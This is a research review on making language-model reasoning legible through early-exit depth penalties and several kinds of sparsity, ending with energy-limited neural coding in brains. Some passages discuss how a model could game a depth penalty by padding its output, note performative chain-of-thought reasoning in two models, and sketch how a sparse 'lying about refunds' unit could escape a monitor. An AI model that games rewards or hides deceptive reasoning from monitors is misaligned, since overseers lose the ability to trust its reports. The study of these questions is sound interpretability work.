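Pavlova and colleagues want to use early exit to change where a model reasons. The team's earlier post, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* (Karthik, Liza and Mariia, 2025), gives the fullest version of the argument. If a model has to stop computing as soon as it can predict the next token, it can no longer use spare layers to prepare for later tokens. To keep its accuracy, it would have to write down intermediate results that it used to hold in its activations. The team expects the model to do less hidden planning and its answers to depend more on what it writes.

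A developer could also limit hidden computation by training a small model to reason at length. The team thinks this would cost too much, because reinforcement learning is a less efficient way to gain ability than the initial training on text. Some work, such as recalling a fact, is also more efficient inside a forward pass. Early exit keeps the full depth available for tokens that need it. The team hopes companies will adopt it because it saves computation as well as for safety.

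### What Pavlova and colleagues built and found

Pavlova and colleagues added a small exit head after every fifth layer. Each head reads the residual stream and outputs a probability of stopping, and the model stops at random with that probability. Once it stops, the residual stream is frozen and goes straight to the output step. The skipped layers' attention entries for that token come from the frozen stream, so later tokens can still attend to it at every layer.

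The first stage of training, calibration, teaches the model when it can stop without changing its output. The original full-depth model serves as the teacher. For each token, the researchers measure how far each layer's prediction is from the last layer's, using the KL divergence *D*, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ. The target probability of stopping at a layer, if the model has not already stopped, is

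*s* = 2 × (1 − σ(*k* × *D*))

where σ is the sigmoid function and *k*, the KL factor, sets how strict the rule is. Identical predictions give *s* = 1. If *D* is 1, *s* is about 0.54 with *k* = 1 but only 0.04 with *k* = 4. The model learns to match these probabilities and the teacher's predictions at the same time.

They tried five KL factors on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 rated the coherence of the model's answers to 50 GSM8K problems on a scale from 1 to 10.

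| KL factor | Coherence | Tokens that exited early | Average share of layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% |
| 2.0 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% |

Skipping an average of about six of the 28 layers ruined the text. For later experiments, the researchers chose a factor of 1.0, at which the model skipped fewer than two layers.

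In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for stopping even earlier:

reward = task score − λ × average exit layer − β × divergence from the original model

The last term discourages the model from writing very differently from the original. Pavlova and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Over five runs, the average share of layers used per token fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% just after calibration to between 55% and 60%, above the original model's accuracy. Coherence remained stable, slightly below the original's.

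The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a depth penalty is harmless. Training also rewarded correct answers, so accuracy might have risen as much or more without the penalty, and the paper reports no such comparison. Each test had only 60 questions, so the standard error of a single run's accuracy is about six percentage points. Depth also fell only slightly. The model mostly learned to skip its last layer, and stopped earlier only on some easy tokens, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

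Pavlova and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use slightly less depth, but they did not test whether the chains of thought became more faithful or easier to monitor. Their results also leave open whether any reasoning moved into the text.

### Would the text carry the reasoning?

Karthik and colleagues acknowledge that a model that uses fewer layers may write more without writing anything useful. It might settle on an answer in its first layers, then write filler that looks like reasoning. Some models can also use content-free tokens to gain computation, so even text that improves accuracy need not explain the answer. The team proposes replacing parts of the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes.

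Some evidence suggests that skipping layers produces extra text of little value. Kang, Song and Kim (2025), in *LiteStage*, skipped parts of layers in small models without retraining them. The models often wrote more tokens, sometimes so many that the whole response took longer than at full depth. Confidence in the tokens fell as the text went on, and the researchers cut off the low-confidence tokens, which they treated as mostly redundant. But these models were not trained to exit early, so the extra text may have come from damage caused by skipping. A model trained with a depth penalty could learn to use the extra text.

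Hidden planning could also survive in the lower layers. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on short stories that state a chain of family relations and end by asking how two people are related. The trained models began combining relations before the question appeared. When the researchers trained all the weights, the models did this at every depth, including in the earliest layers. An early exit would preserve much of this computation, and later tokens could use the results because attention can still read the frozen stream.

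The penalty also applies only to the average exit layer. If 90 tokens exit at layer 20 and 10 run through all 28 layers, the average is 20.8, but on each of those 10 tokens the model can still do as long a hidden calculation in one forward pass as it could before the penalty.

### Charging for length and depth together

A developer who wants to save money would probably penalize tokens as well as layers. The simplest way to penalize both is to count layer steps, where one step is one layer run for one token. A 28-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens at full depth uses 28,000 layer steps. If it writes 1,200 tokens and exits at layer 23 on average, it uses 27,600, so the longer response gets a slightly smaller penalty. At that average depth, the same is true of any response up to 1,217 tokens.

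This leaves some incentive to move reasoning into the text, but a stronger one to cut text. Writing 950 tokens at full depth takes 26,600 steps. If the model can drop 50 tokens without getting the answer wrong, it saves 1,400 steps, whereas using less depth and more text saves 400. The dropped tokens might be padding or the sentence that mentions a hint.

The example also assumes larger depth savings than calibration achieved with coherent text. At a KL factor of 1.0, the model used about 26.2 layers per token. It could add only 68 tokens per thousand before the longer response used more computation.

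Separate penalties on length and depth have a similar problem. At Aggarwal and Welleck's rate of 0.0003 per token, 200 extra tokens add 0.06 to the length penalty. Exiting five layers earlier would outweigh this only if the depth penalty were more than 0.012 per layer.

Pavlova and colleagues avoid the conflict by penalizing only average depth, but this creates an incentive to pad the output. Suppose the model leaves its 1,000 full-depth tokens unchanged and adds 500 trivial ones that exit at layer 10. Its average depth falls from 28 to 22, while its total rises from 28,000 to 33,000 layer steps. The penalty on divergence from the original model should discourage some padding, though probably less if that model was already wordy. A penalty on total layer steps would discourage padding, but it would also bring back the incentive to cut useful text.

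### Do harder problems use more layers?

The effect of a depth penalty also depends on how models use their layers without one. If the upper layers do little on most tokens, a model can skip them with little loss, but they hold little hidden reasoning that could move into the text.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 models did not use more layers for harder problems. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their layers than the models they were trained from, which suggests that they reason better because they write more.

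Curth and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in April 2026. They varied difficulty by changing the number of family relations in the chain, and looked only at the token that gave the answer. Several of the larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, reached plausible answers a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. After training on the task, models used more layers to combine information for longer chains. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

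Averaging could hide a lot, because depth varies greatly from token to token. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to find the layer at which each token's prediction comes close to the final one. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. Across eight model settings and four sets of hard problems, the share of tokens that settled in roughly the last 15% of layers had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. The individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.98, and each came from only five groups of responses. If late-settling tokens do contribute to correct answers, a strong depth penalty could harm the most important steps.

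The last layers may matter less for reasoning. In almost all the models that Curth and colleagues examined, these layers spread probability out over other tokens after the model had narrowed down its answer. Qwen3-4B mostly learned to skip its last layer, so it may have lost this final adjustment but very little hidden reasoning.

In the example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" began to appear in earlier layers the second time the model wrote it. This does support the argument for moving reasoning into text, since a written result may take less depth to reuse. However, GPT-2's second "plasma" appeared only in the last layers, so writing a word down does not always have this effect.

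## Sparsity pressure and the readability of internal representations

Pavlova and colleagues designed their depth penalty to move reasoning from a model's activations into its text. Sparsity pressure leaves the reasoning inside the network but limits how many weights or units it can use, which may make the reasoning easier to read.

### Four kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most connections in the network have a weight of zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that most units output zero on any one input, and the active units may change from one input to the next. Expert sparsity means that most of the sub-networks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model are idle on any one token. Almost all the weights in such a model are still non-zero, and many units inside a chosen expert may be active.

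A feature is anything about the input that a network could usefully represent, such as the text being in French or a word starting with S. A feature is sparse if most inputs lack it. Developers can limit or penalise weights, units and experts, but how rare a feature is depends mostly on the data. Rare features make a network more likely to store many features in the same units, while a penalty on activity or connections can make this less likely.

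### Why features share units

A network would be easy to read if each unit stood for one feature. In large language models, most units instead respond to several unrelated features, which researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained how this can arise with a network small enough to understand completely. It takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into *m* numbers, and tries to recover the original list:

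h = W x

y = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared difference between *y* and *x*, with more weight on more important features.

Up to *m* features can have directions at right angles to each other, so that they don't interfere. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same network, the directions of more than *m* features have to overlap, so each active feature looks like slight activity in others. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, with this interference as a result.

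Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were common, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

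Two features stored as an opposite pair interfere less often when each is rare. Suppose features A and B share one dimension, with A stored as +1 and B as −1. If only one is active, the sign shows which it is, and the ReLU removes the negative reading for the other. If both are active at the same strength, they cancel out and the network loses both. When each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, both are present in 25% of inputs. When each is present in a tenth, both are present in only 1%, so the network can store a second feature with little loss.

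The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large network has room for very many rare features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, though they say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models generalise.

Superposition often spreads a feature over many units, which increases a penalty on activity or connections. A feature stored as a vector of length 1 has a summed activity of 1 if it uses a single unit, but 4 if it is spread evenly over 16 units, each with an activity of 0.25. A later unit that reads the feature needs one connection in the first case and 16 in the second.

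Penalties on activity do not stop two rare features from sharing one unit, because the shared unit is no more active than two separate units would be in total. The network also needs enough units to give each feature its own. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active units in each feed-forward block and sets the others to zero. Its units mostly responded to one concept each, and moderately widening the network could offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity.

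### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In the most detailed test of weight sparsity, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. They limited the number of non-zero weights directly instead of penalizing them. After every training step, they kept the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough.

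The researchers also limited activations mildly, keeping only the strongest quarter at several points in each layer. Stricter limits gave a worse trade-off between ability and interpretability. On a small language task, penalising an estimate of the number of non-zero weights worked slightly worse than the fixed limit.

Gao and colleagues exempted one part of the model from the sparsity limit. They added a full table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, so that the model would not use its scarce weights to memorise common pairs. They were deliberately using the substitution this report has been testing, by moving work into an unrestricted channel that people can easily read.

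To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. They gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) a switch. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They then trained the switches to minimise both the task error and the number of active nodes, to find the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 86%.

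Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. At any given task error, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the ordinary models' circuits. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit decides whether to close a string of text in Python with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in four steps:

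1. The model reads the token that opens the string. In the first feed-forward part, one neuron becomes active for either kind of quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Both neurons write their values to the residual stream at that position.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head searches the earlier positions for the first neuron's signal and so attends to the opening mark.
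4. The head copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope people could find such circuits without choosing a task first. They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose main channels have 283 connections.

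The evidence for the explanation of the bracket circuit is unusually good. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and this happened in both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability.

### What sparse weights cost

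For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both. Even so, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability.

A network with very few nonzero weights is expensive to run because computer chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered zeros prevent efficient use of the faster circuits. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore doesn't make the network cheaper to run, so a developer who wants to save money has little reason to do it.

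Milder sparsity reduces accuracy less. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that a model with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in formal proofs, stayed accurate with 75% of its weights at zero. But keeping one weight in four is much milder than keeping one in 1,000. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as challenging.

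Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. They suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, and have tried training "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

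### Do small circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the whole model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's Fellows Program, tested this in February 2026 on models trained on simple stories. It confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can construct them for behaviour the model doesn't have. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for predicting "he" or "she".

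Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the training examples, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The researcher ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

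According to the replication, these results are stronger evidence against the search than against sparse training. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

Whether pruning appears to shrink a circuit also depends on whether its size is counted in weights or nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising a class of image, such as alligators, then contained about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because there were fewer weights throughout the model. Counted in nodes, the circuits grew slightly. They contained 15.0% of all nodes in the original model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points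 more after pruning.

Gao and colleagues counted connections, so some of their 16-fold reduction could have the same explanation. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of its three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Zhang also removed weights from a finished model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their models under the limit, so the models could adapt to it during training.

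Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, for example "before a number between 200 and 299". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

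Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text cannot pass. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, and the share that passed reliably on new text.

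| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model, same architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they differ only in sparsity. The share of non-zero weights that were interpretable in this sense was about six times as high in the sparse model, but nine tenths of its non-zero weights still had no reliable rule. A rule also explains only when a weight matters, not what the network does with it.

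Ordinary networks may be more readable than the theory of superposition suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer. Researchers can therefore sometimes find an intermediate step that a model hasn't written down, even if the model wasn't trained to be sparse.

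### Experts and attention

Expert sparsity is the form of sparsity that developers already use, because it saves computation. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted Elhage and colleagues' toy network to test whether expert sparsity also reduces superposition. They compared one network with six dimensions to three experts with two dimensions each. The single network stored ten features and the experts eight, but features in different experts could not interfere with each other. Superposition decreased further with more, smaller experts. The experts made somewhat larger errors than the single network, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

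Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code, and limited how many neurons each probe could read. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron devoted to that concept. In expert-based models, probes that read a single neuron often worked almost as well as probes that read many, while in ordinary models they usually did much worse. The effect was weaker in Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts for each token, than in a Qwen3 model that activates about 6%.

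The comparison favours the expert-based models in two ways. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer, so these models had many more chances to contain a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the model had sent to it. This routing had already done some of the sorting, so a neuron that seems to respond to only one concept on those tokens might respond to others on different tokens.

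Researchers disagree about whether a whole expert has an identifiable function. Herbst and colleagues found experts with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that the features that send tokens to an expert are often unrelated, and *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites studies in which the choice of expert matched human subject areas only weakly. Both sides could be right, because an expert might contain single-purpose neurons for several unrelated tasks. *RouterInterp* also cites work in which using far more experts made the choice of expert easier to interpret.

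Attention can be sparse as well, if each token reads from only a few earlier ones. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every possible connection between two tokens in a finished model. They then trained the model to

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction error ≤ τ

where τ is slightly above the original model's error. With the penalties described earlier, a developer chooses the coefficient and accepts whatever loss of accuracy follows. Here the developer chooses the acceptable loss, and the training program adjusts the pressure to match.

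GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Most of the original connections evidently contributed little to predicting ordinary text. Circuits for simple tasks, such as copying a sequence of letters, needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. But the training sequences were only 64 and 512 tokens long, and a long chain of thought may need connections that a short passage doesn't.

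### When sparsity hides a concept

A charge on activity favours whatever code is cheapest for the data, and its units need not match the concepts people would look for. The clearest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate the features that a finished model has stored in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the model's activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Training usually minimises

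reconstruction error + λ × sum of the latents

so that only a few latents are active at once. Ideally, each would stand for one concept.

Suppose the model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for "snake". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. The word "snake" always activates both. If each feature has its own latent, the summed activity for the word is 1 + 1 = 2.

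The autoencoder could instead use one latent that points halfway between the two directions. Together, the features form a vector of length √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. If every latent's direction must have length 1, the merged latent needs an activation of 1.41 to rebuild this vector exactly. The sparsity penalty for "snake" then falls from 2 to 1.41.

The autoencoder still needs a latent for other words that start with S, but this latent must not activate on "snake". The autoencoder can achieve this by subtracting the strength of the "snake" feature from that of the "starts with S" feature, which gives 1 for "sock" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake". In a text with 1,000 words starting with S, 50 of them "snake", separate latents incur a total penalty of 1,050. The merged version incurs 950 + 50 × 1.41, or about 1,021. Someone looking at examples would probably label the general latent "starts with S" without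 noticing the exception.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They prove that it lowers the penalty whenever one feature always accompanies another. In their version, δ is the share of the general feature that the specific latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1, and the average cost is

P(both features) × (2 − δ) + P(general feature alone)

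Reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, so training favours full absorption. The cost for a word with both features falls from 2 to 1, rather than to 1.41, because the proof allows the merged direction to be longer than 1.

The first test used artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require perfect overlap.

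Chanin and colleagues then examined hundreds of autoencoders trained on real language models and found absorption in every one. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Deleting the "short" latent's activity made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. The deletion no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed only the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the first-letter information for this word in place of the general latent.

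Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the number of missed words but caused more false alarms, and no setting matched an ordinary probe trained to recognise first letters. The true absorption rates are probably higher than reported, because the researchers counted only cases in which the general latent did not activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025) later introduced a measure that includes partial absorption and cases where several latents together replace the general one.

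Chanin and colleagues propose several remedies but do not test them. One is to train a second autoencoder on the directions the first one found. Earlier work used this method to split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Another is attribution dictionary learning, which considers how each latent affects the model's output. A third is to use penalties that treat related latents as a group or a hierarchy, so that a general latent adds no extra penalty when a specific one is active.

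These experiments concern a tool for reading models, not models trained to be sparse. But a language model penalized for each active unit could lower its penalty in the same way. It might have one unit for lying in general and another for lying about refunds, with the general unit inactive whenever the refund unit was active. Someone who monitored only the general unit would then miss lies about refunds.

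Sparse tools can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a network's feed-forward parts with sparse features, each of which can act directly on many later layers. In an artificial network with known workings, the tool could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations with the same output. If this happened with the question about state capitals, the tool would show a direct link from the city to the capital, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never represented the state.

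### Sparse internals and written reasoning

No study seems to have tested whether training a model for sparsity makes its chain of thought more faithful. The closest studies apply sparse autoencoders to models not trained for sparsity. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) found that prompting larger models to reason in writing made their internal features sparser and more coherent, with little effect in small models. This doesn't show that sparsity affects the written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses autoencoders to compare a model's internal features when it answers with and without a chain of thought. It treats similar features as a sign of faithfulness, but doesn't vary the model's sparsity.

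Gao and colleagues' models are too limited for such a test because they only predict short pieces of Python. Mixture-of-experts models do write long chains of thought, but expert sparsity evidently doesn't guarantee that the text reflects the model's reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning in two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

There is also no obvious reason sparsity alone would make a model's text more honest. A limit on weights or units favors computation that uses few of them, and a model can compute an answer that way and still give a false reason for it. Sparsity could help more with checking the text. If researchers could trace a short path from a hint to the answer inside the network, they would know the hint had mattered even when the chain of thought didn't mention it.

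## Energy-limited coding in brains

Brains work under something like sparsity pressure, because every signal a neuron sends uses energy and the supply is limited. The human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. In infants, the brain uses closer to 50%, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Neuroscientists have worked out how limited energy might affect the way neurons represent information, and some of their predictions are exact enough to test.

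### What a spike costs

A resting neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane by pumping sodium out. If its inputs push the voltage past a threshold, sodium rushes in and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. At synapses, where the axon meets other neurons, the spike releases a chemical transmitter that lets sodium into the receiving neurons too. Pumps then have to remove this sodium, using one molecule of ATP, which carries energy in cells, for every three sodium ions.

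Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for a typical neuron in a rodent's brain. The spike itself uses about 384 million ATP molecules, mainly because the axon and its branches are about four centimetres long. The axon has about 8,000 release sites, and Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a packet of transmitter at each spike. Each packet requires 164,000 ATP, mostly for removing sodium from the receiving neuron, so 2,000 packets add 328 million, bringing the total to about 710 million ATP per spike. Maintaining the resting voltage of the neuron and its supporting cell uses 444 million ATP per second, so one spike uses as much energy as 1.6 seconds at rest.

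The largest correction to this budget is to the energy used by a spike. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, from measurements on squid, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used newer measurements from mammals and revised this to 1.24 times the minimum. That lowers the energy used by a spike, excluding its effects at synapses, to about 119 million ATP molecules, the figure used in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. In the revised budget, spikes account for 21% of the energy used for signalling in the cerebral cortex, down from 47%, and the receiving side of synapses accounts for 50%, up from 34%.

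Other errors may have led the early budgets to underestimate the energy used by signals. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that these budgets assumed too low a chance of transmitter release. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, adds that they may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the transmitter packets.

### How many neurons can fire at once

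Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the rodent budget to the human cortex, where neurons have longer axons and more synapses. He estimated 2.4 billion ATP per spike, 3.3 times the rodent figure. He then calculated how many spikes the cortex can afford:

1. Measurements of glucose use imply that the whole cortex gets about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, runs the sodium pumps.
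3. Maintaining resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Shared among 19 billion neurons, this pays for an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one spike every six seconds.

A neuron active during a task might fire ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second. If all other neurons were silent, the energy budget would support this rate in one neuron out of 312.

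The exact number is sensitive to its assumptions because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large, uncertain quantities. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the sustainable rate would fall from 0.16 to 0.02 spikes per second. At 60%, it would rise to 0.30. Lennie also combined several assumptions that all allowed more spikes and got 0.94 spikes per second, or about one strongly active neuron in 53. Applying the later sodium correction alone to his figures gives about 0.22 spikes per second, or one strongly active neuron in 230. The conclusion that only a few percent of neurons can be strongly active at once holds under all these changes.

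Recordings don't obviously match such low rates. In freely moving rats, cortical neurons average between 1.5 and 4 spikes per second. Human neurons may fire less, since each spike uses more energy and human cortex uses about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex. Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which would make recorded averages too high.

The calculation treats the brain's energy supply as fixed, and there is good evidence for this. Jamadar and colleagues (2025) estimate that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, calculated from recordings in primates that noticing a change in a stimulus alters local energy use by less than 6%. They suggest this is because some neurons fire more while others fire less. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with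 a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that energy use per neuron is also fairly constant across species, and infers that it may be close to its limit.

Individual regions can still briefly use more than their share of energy. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when people go from darkness to a rich, flickering display. Lennie estimated that this would let between one in 63 and one in 25 of its neurons be busy, with the lower fraction more likely. He suggests that the brain needs attention partly because it can't supply enough energy for this much activity everywhere at once.

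### Redundancy reduction and sparse coding

Two influential theories of neural coding predict that brains use neurons economically, but neither was based on a limit on energy. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses remove redundancy, meaning anything in a message that the receiver could predict from the rest of it. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, for example, so an eye could send the same information with fewer signals by reporting where brightness changes instead of reporting every point. Barlow later argued that very few neurons are active at once in the higher stages of the brain.

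He called this tendency "economy of impulses". *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (Levy and Baxter, 1996) points out that the most economical code in this sense is the one with the least redundancy, however much energy its spikes use. If energy doesn't matter, a neuron that can either fire or stay silent conveys the most information by firing half the time, which is far from sparse.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced a sparse coding model, a network trained to rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a set of learned patterns. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training penalised both reconstruction errors and the units' activity. After training, each unit responded to a short edge at a particular position and angle, much as many neurons do in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input.

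Of the two theories, only sparse coding includes a term that works like a penalty on energy use. Olshausen and Field justified this term by the structure of images rather than by energy, arguing that a few causes, such as edges, account for any one natural image. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* explains that the usual penalty, the sum of all activity, can be read as energy use only under two assumptions, that more activity means more spikes and that only spikes use energy. The second assumption is false, because silent neurons also use energy. The model's success therefore supports the idea that sparse codes suit natural images, but it is weak evidence that they arose because they save energy.

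### The best firing probability

Levy and Baxter put energy into the theory directly. In their simplest case, a neuron either fires or stays silent in each short time window. Silence costs 1 unit of energy, a spike costs *r* units, and the neuron fires with probability *p*. The information per window, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the average energy is

E = (1 − p) + r p = 1 + (r − 1) p

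An energy-efficient code maximises H/E. At the maximum, a small change in *p* must change H and E by the same proportion, which requires

E × log₂((1 − p)/p) = (r − 1) × H

Writing out H and E puts the term −(r − 1) p log₂ p on both sides, where it cancels. The remaining terms combine to give log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^r

So a spike should be as likely as *r* silences in a row, which would use the same energy. The table compares the best firing probability with a probability of one half.

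| Cost of a spike (*r*) | Best *p* | Bits per window | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

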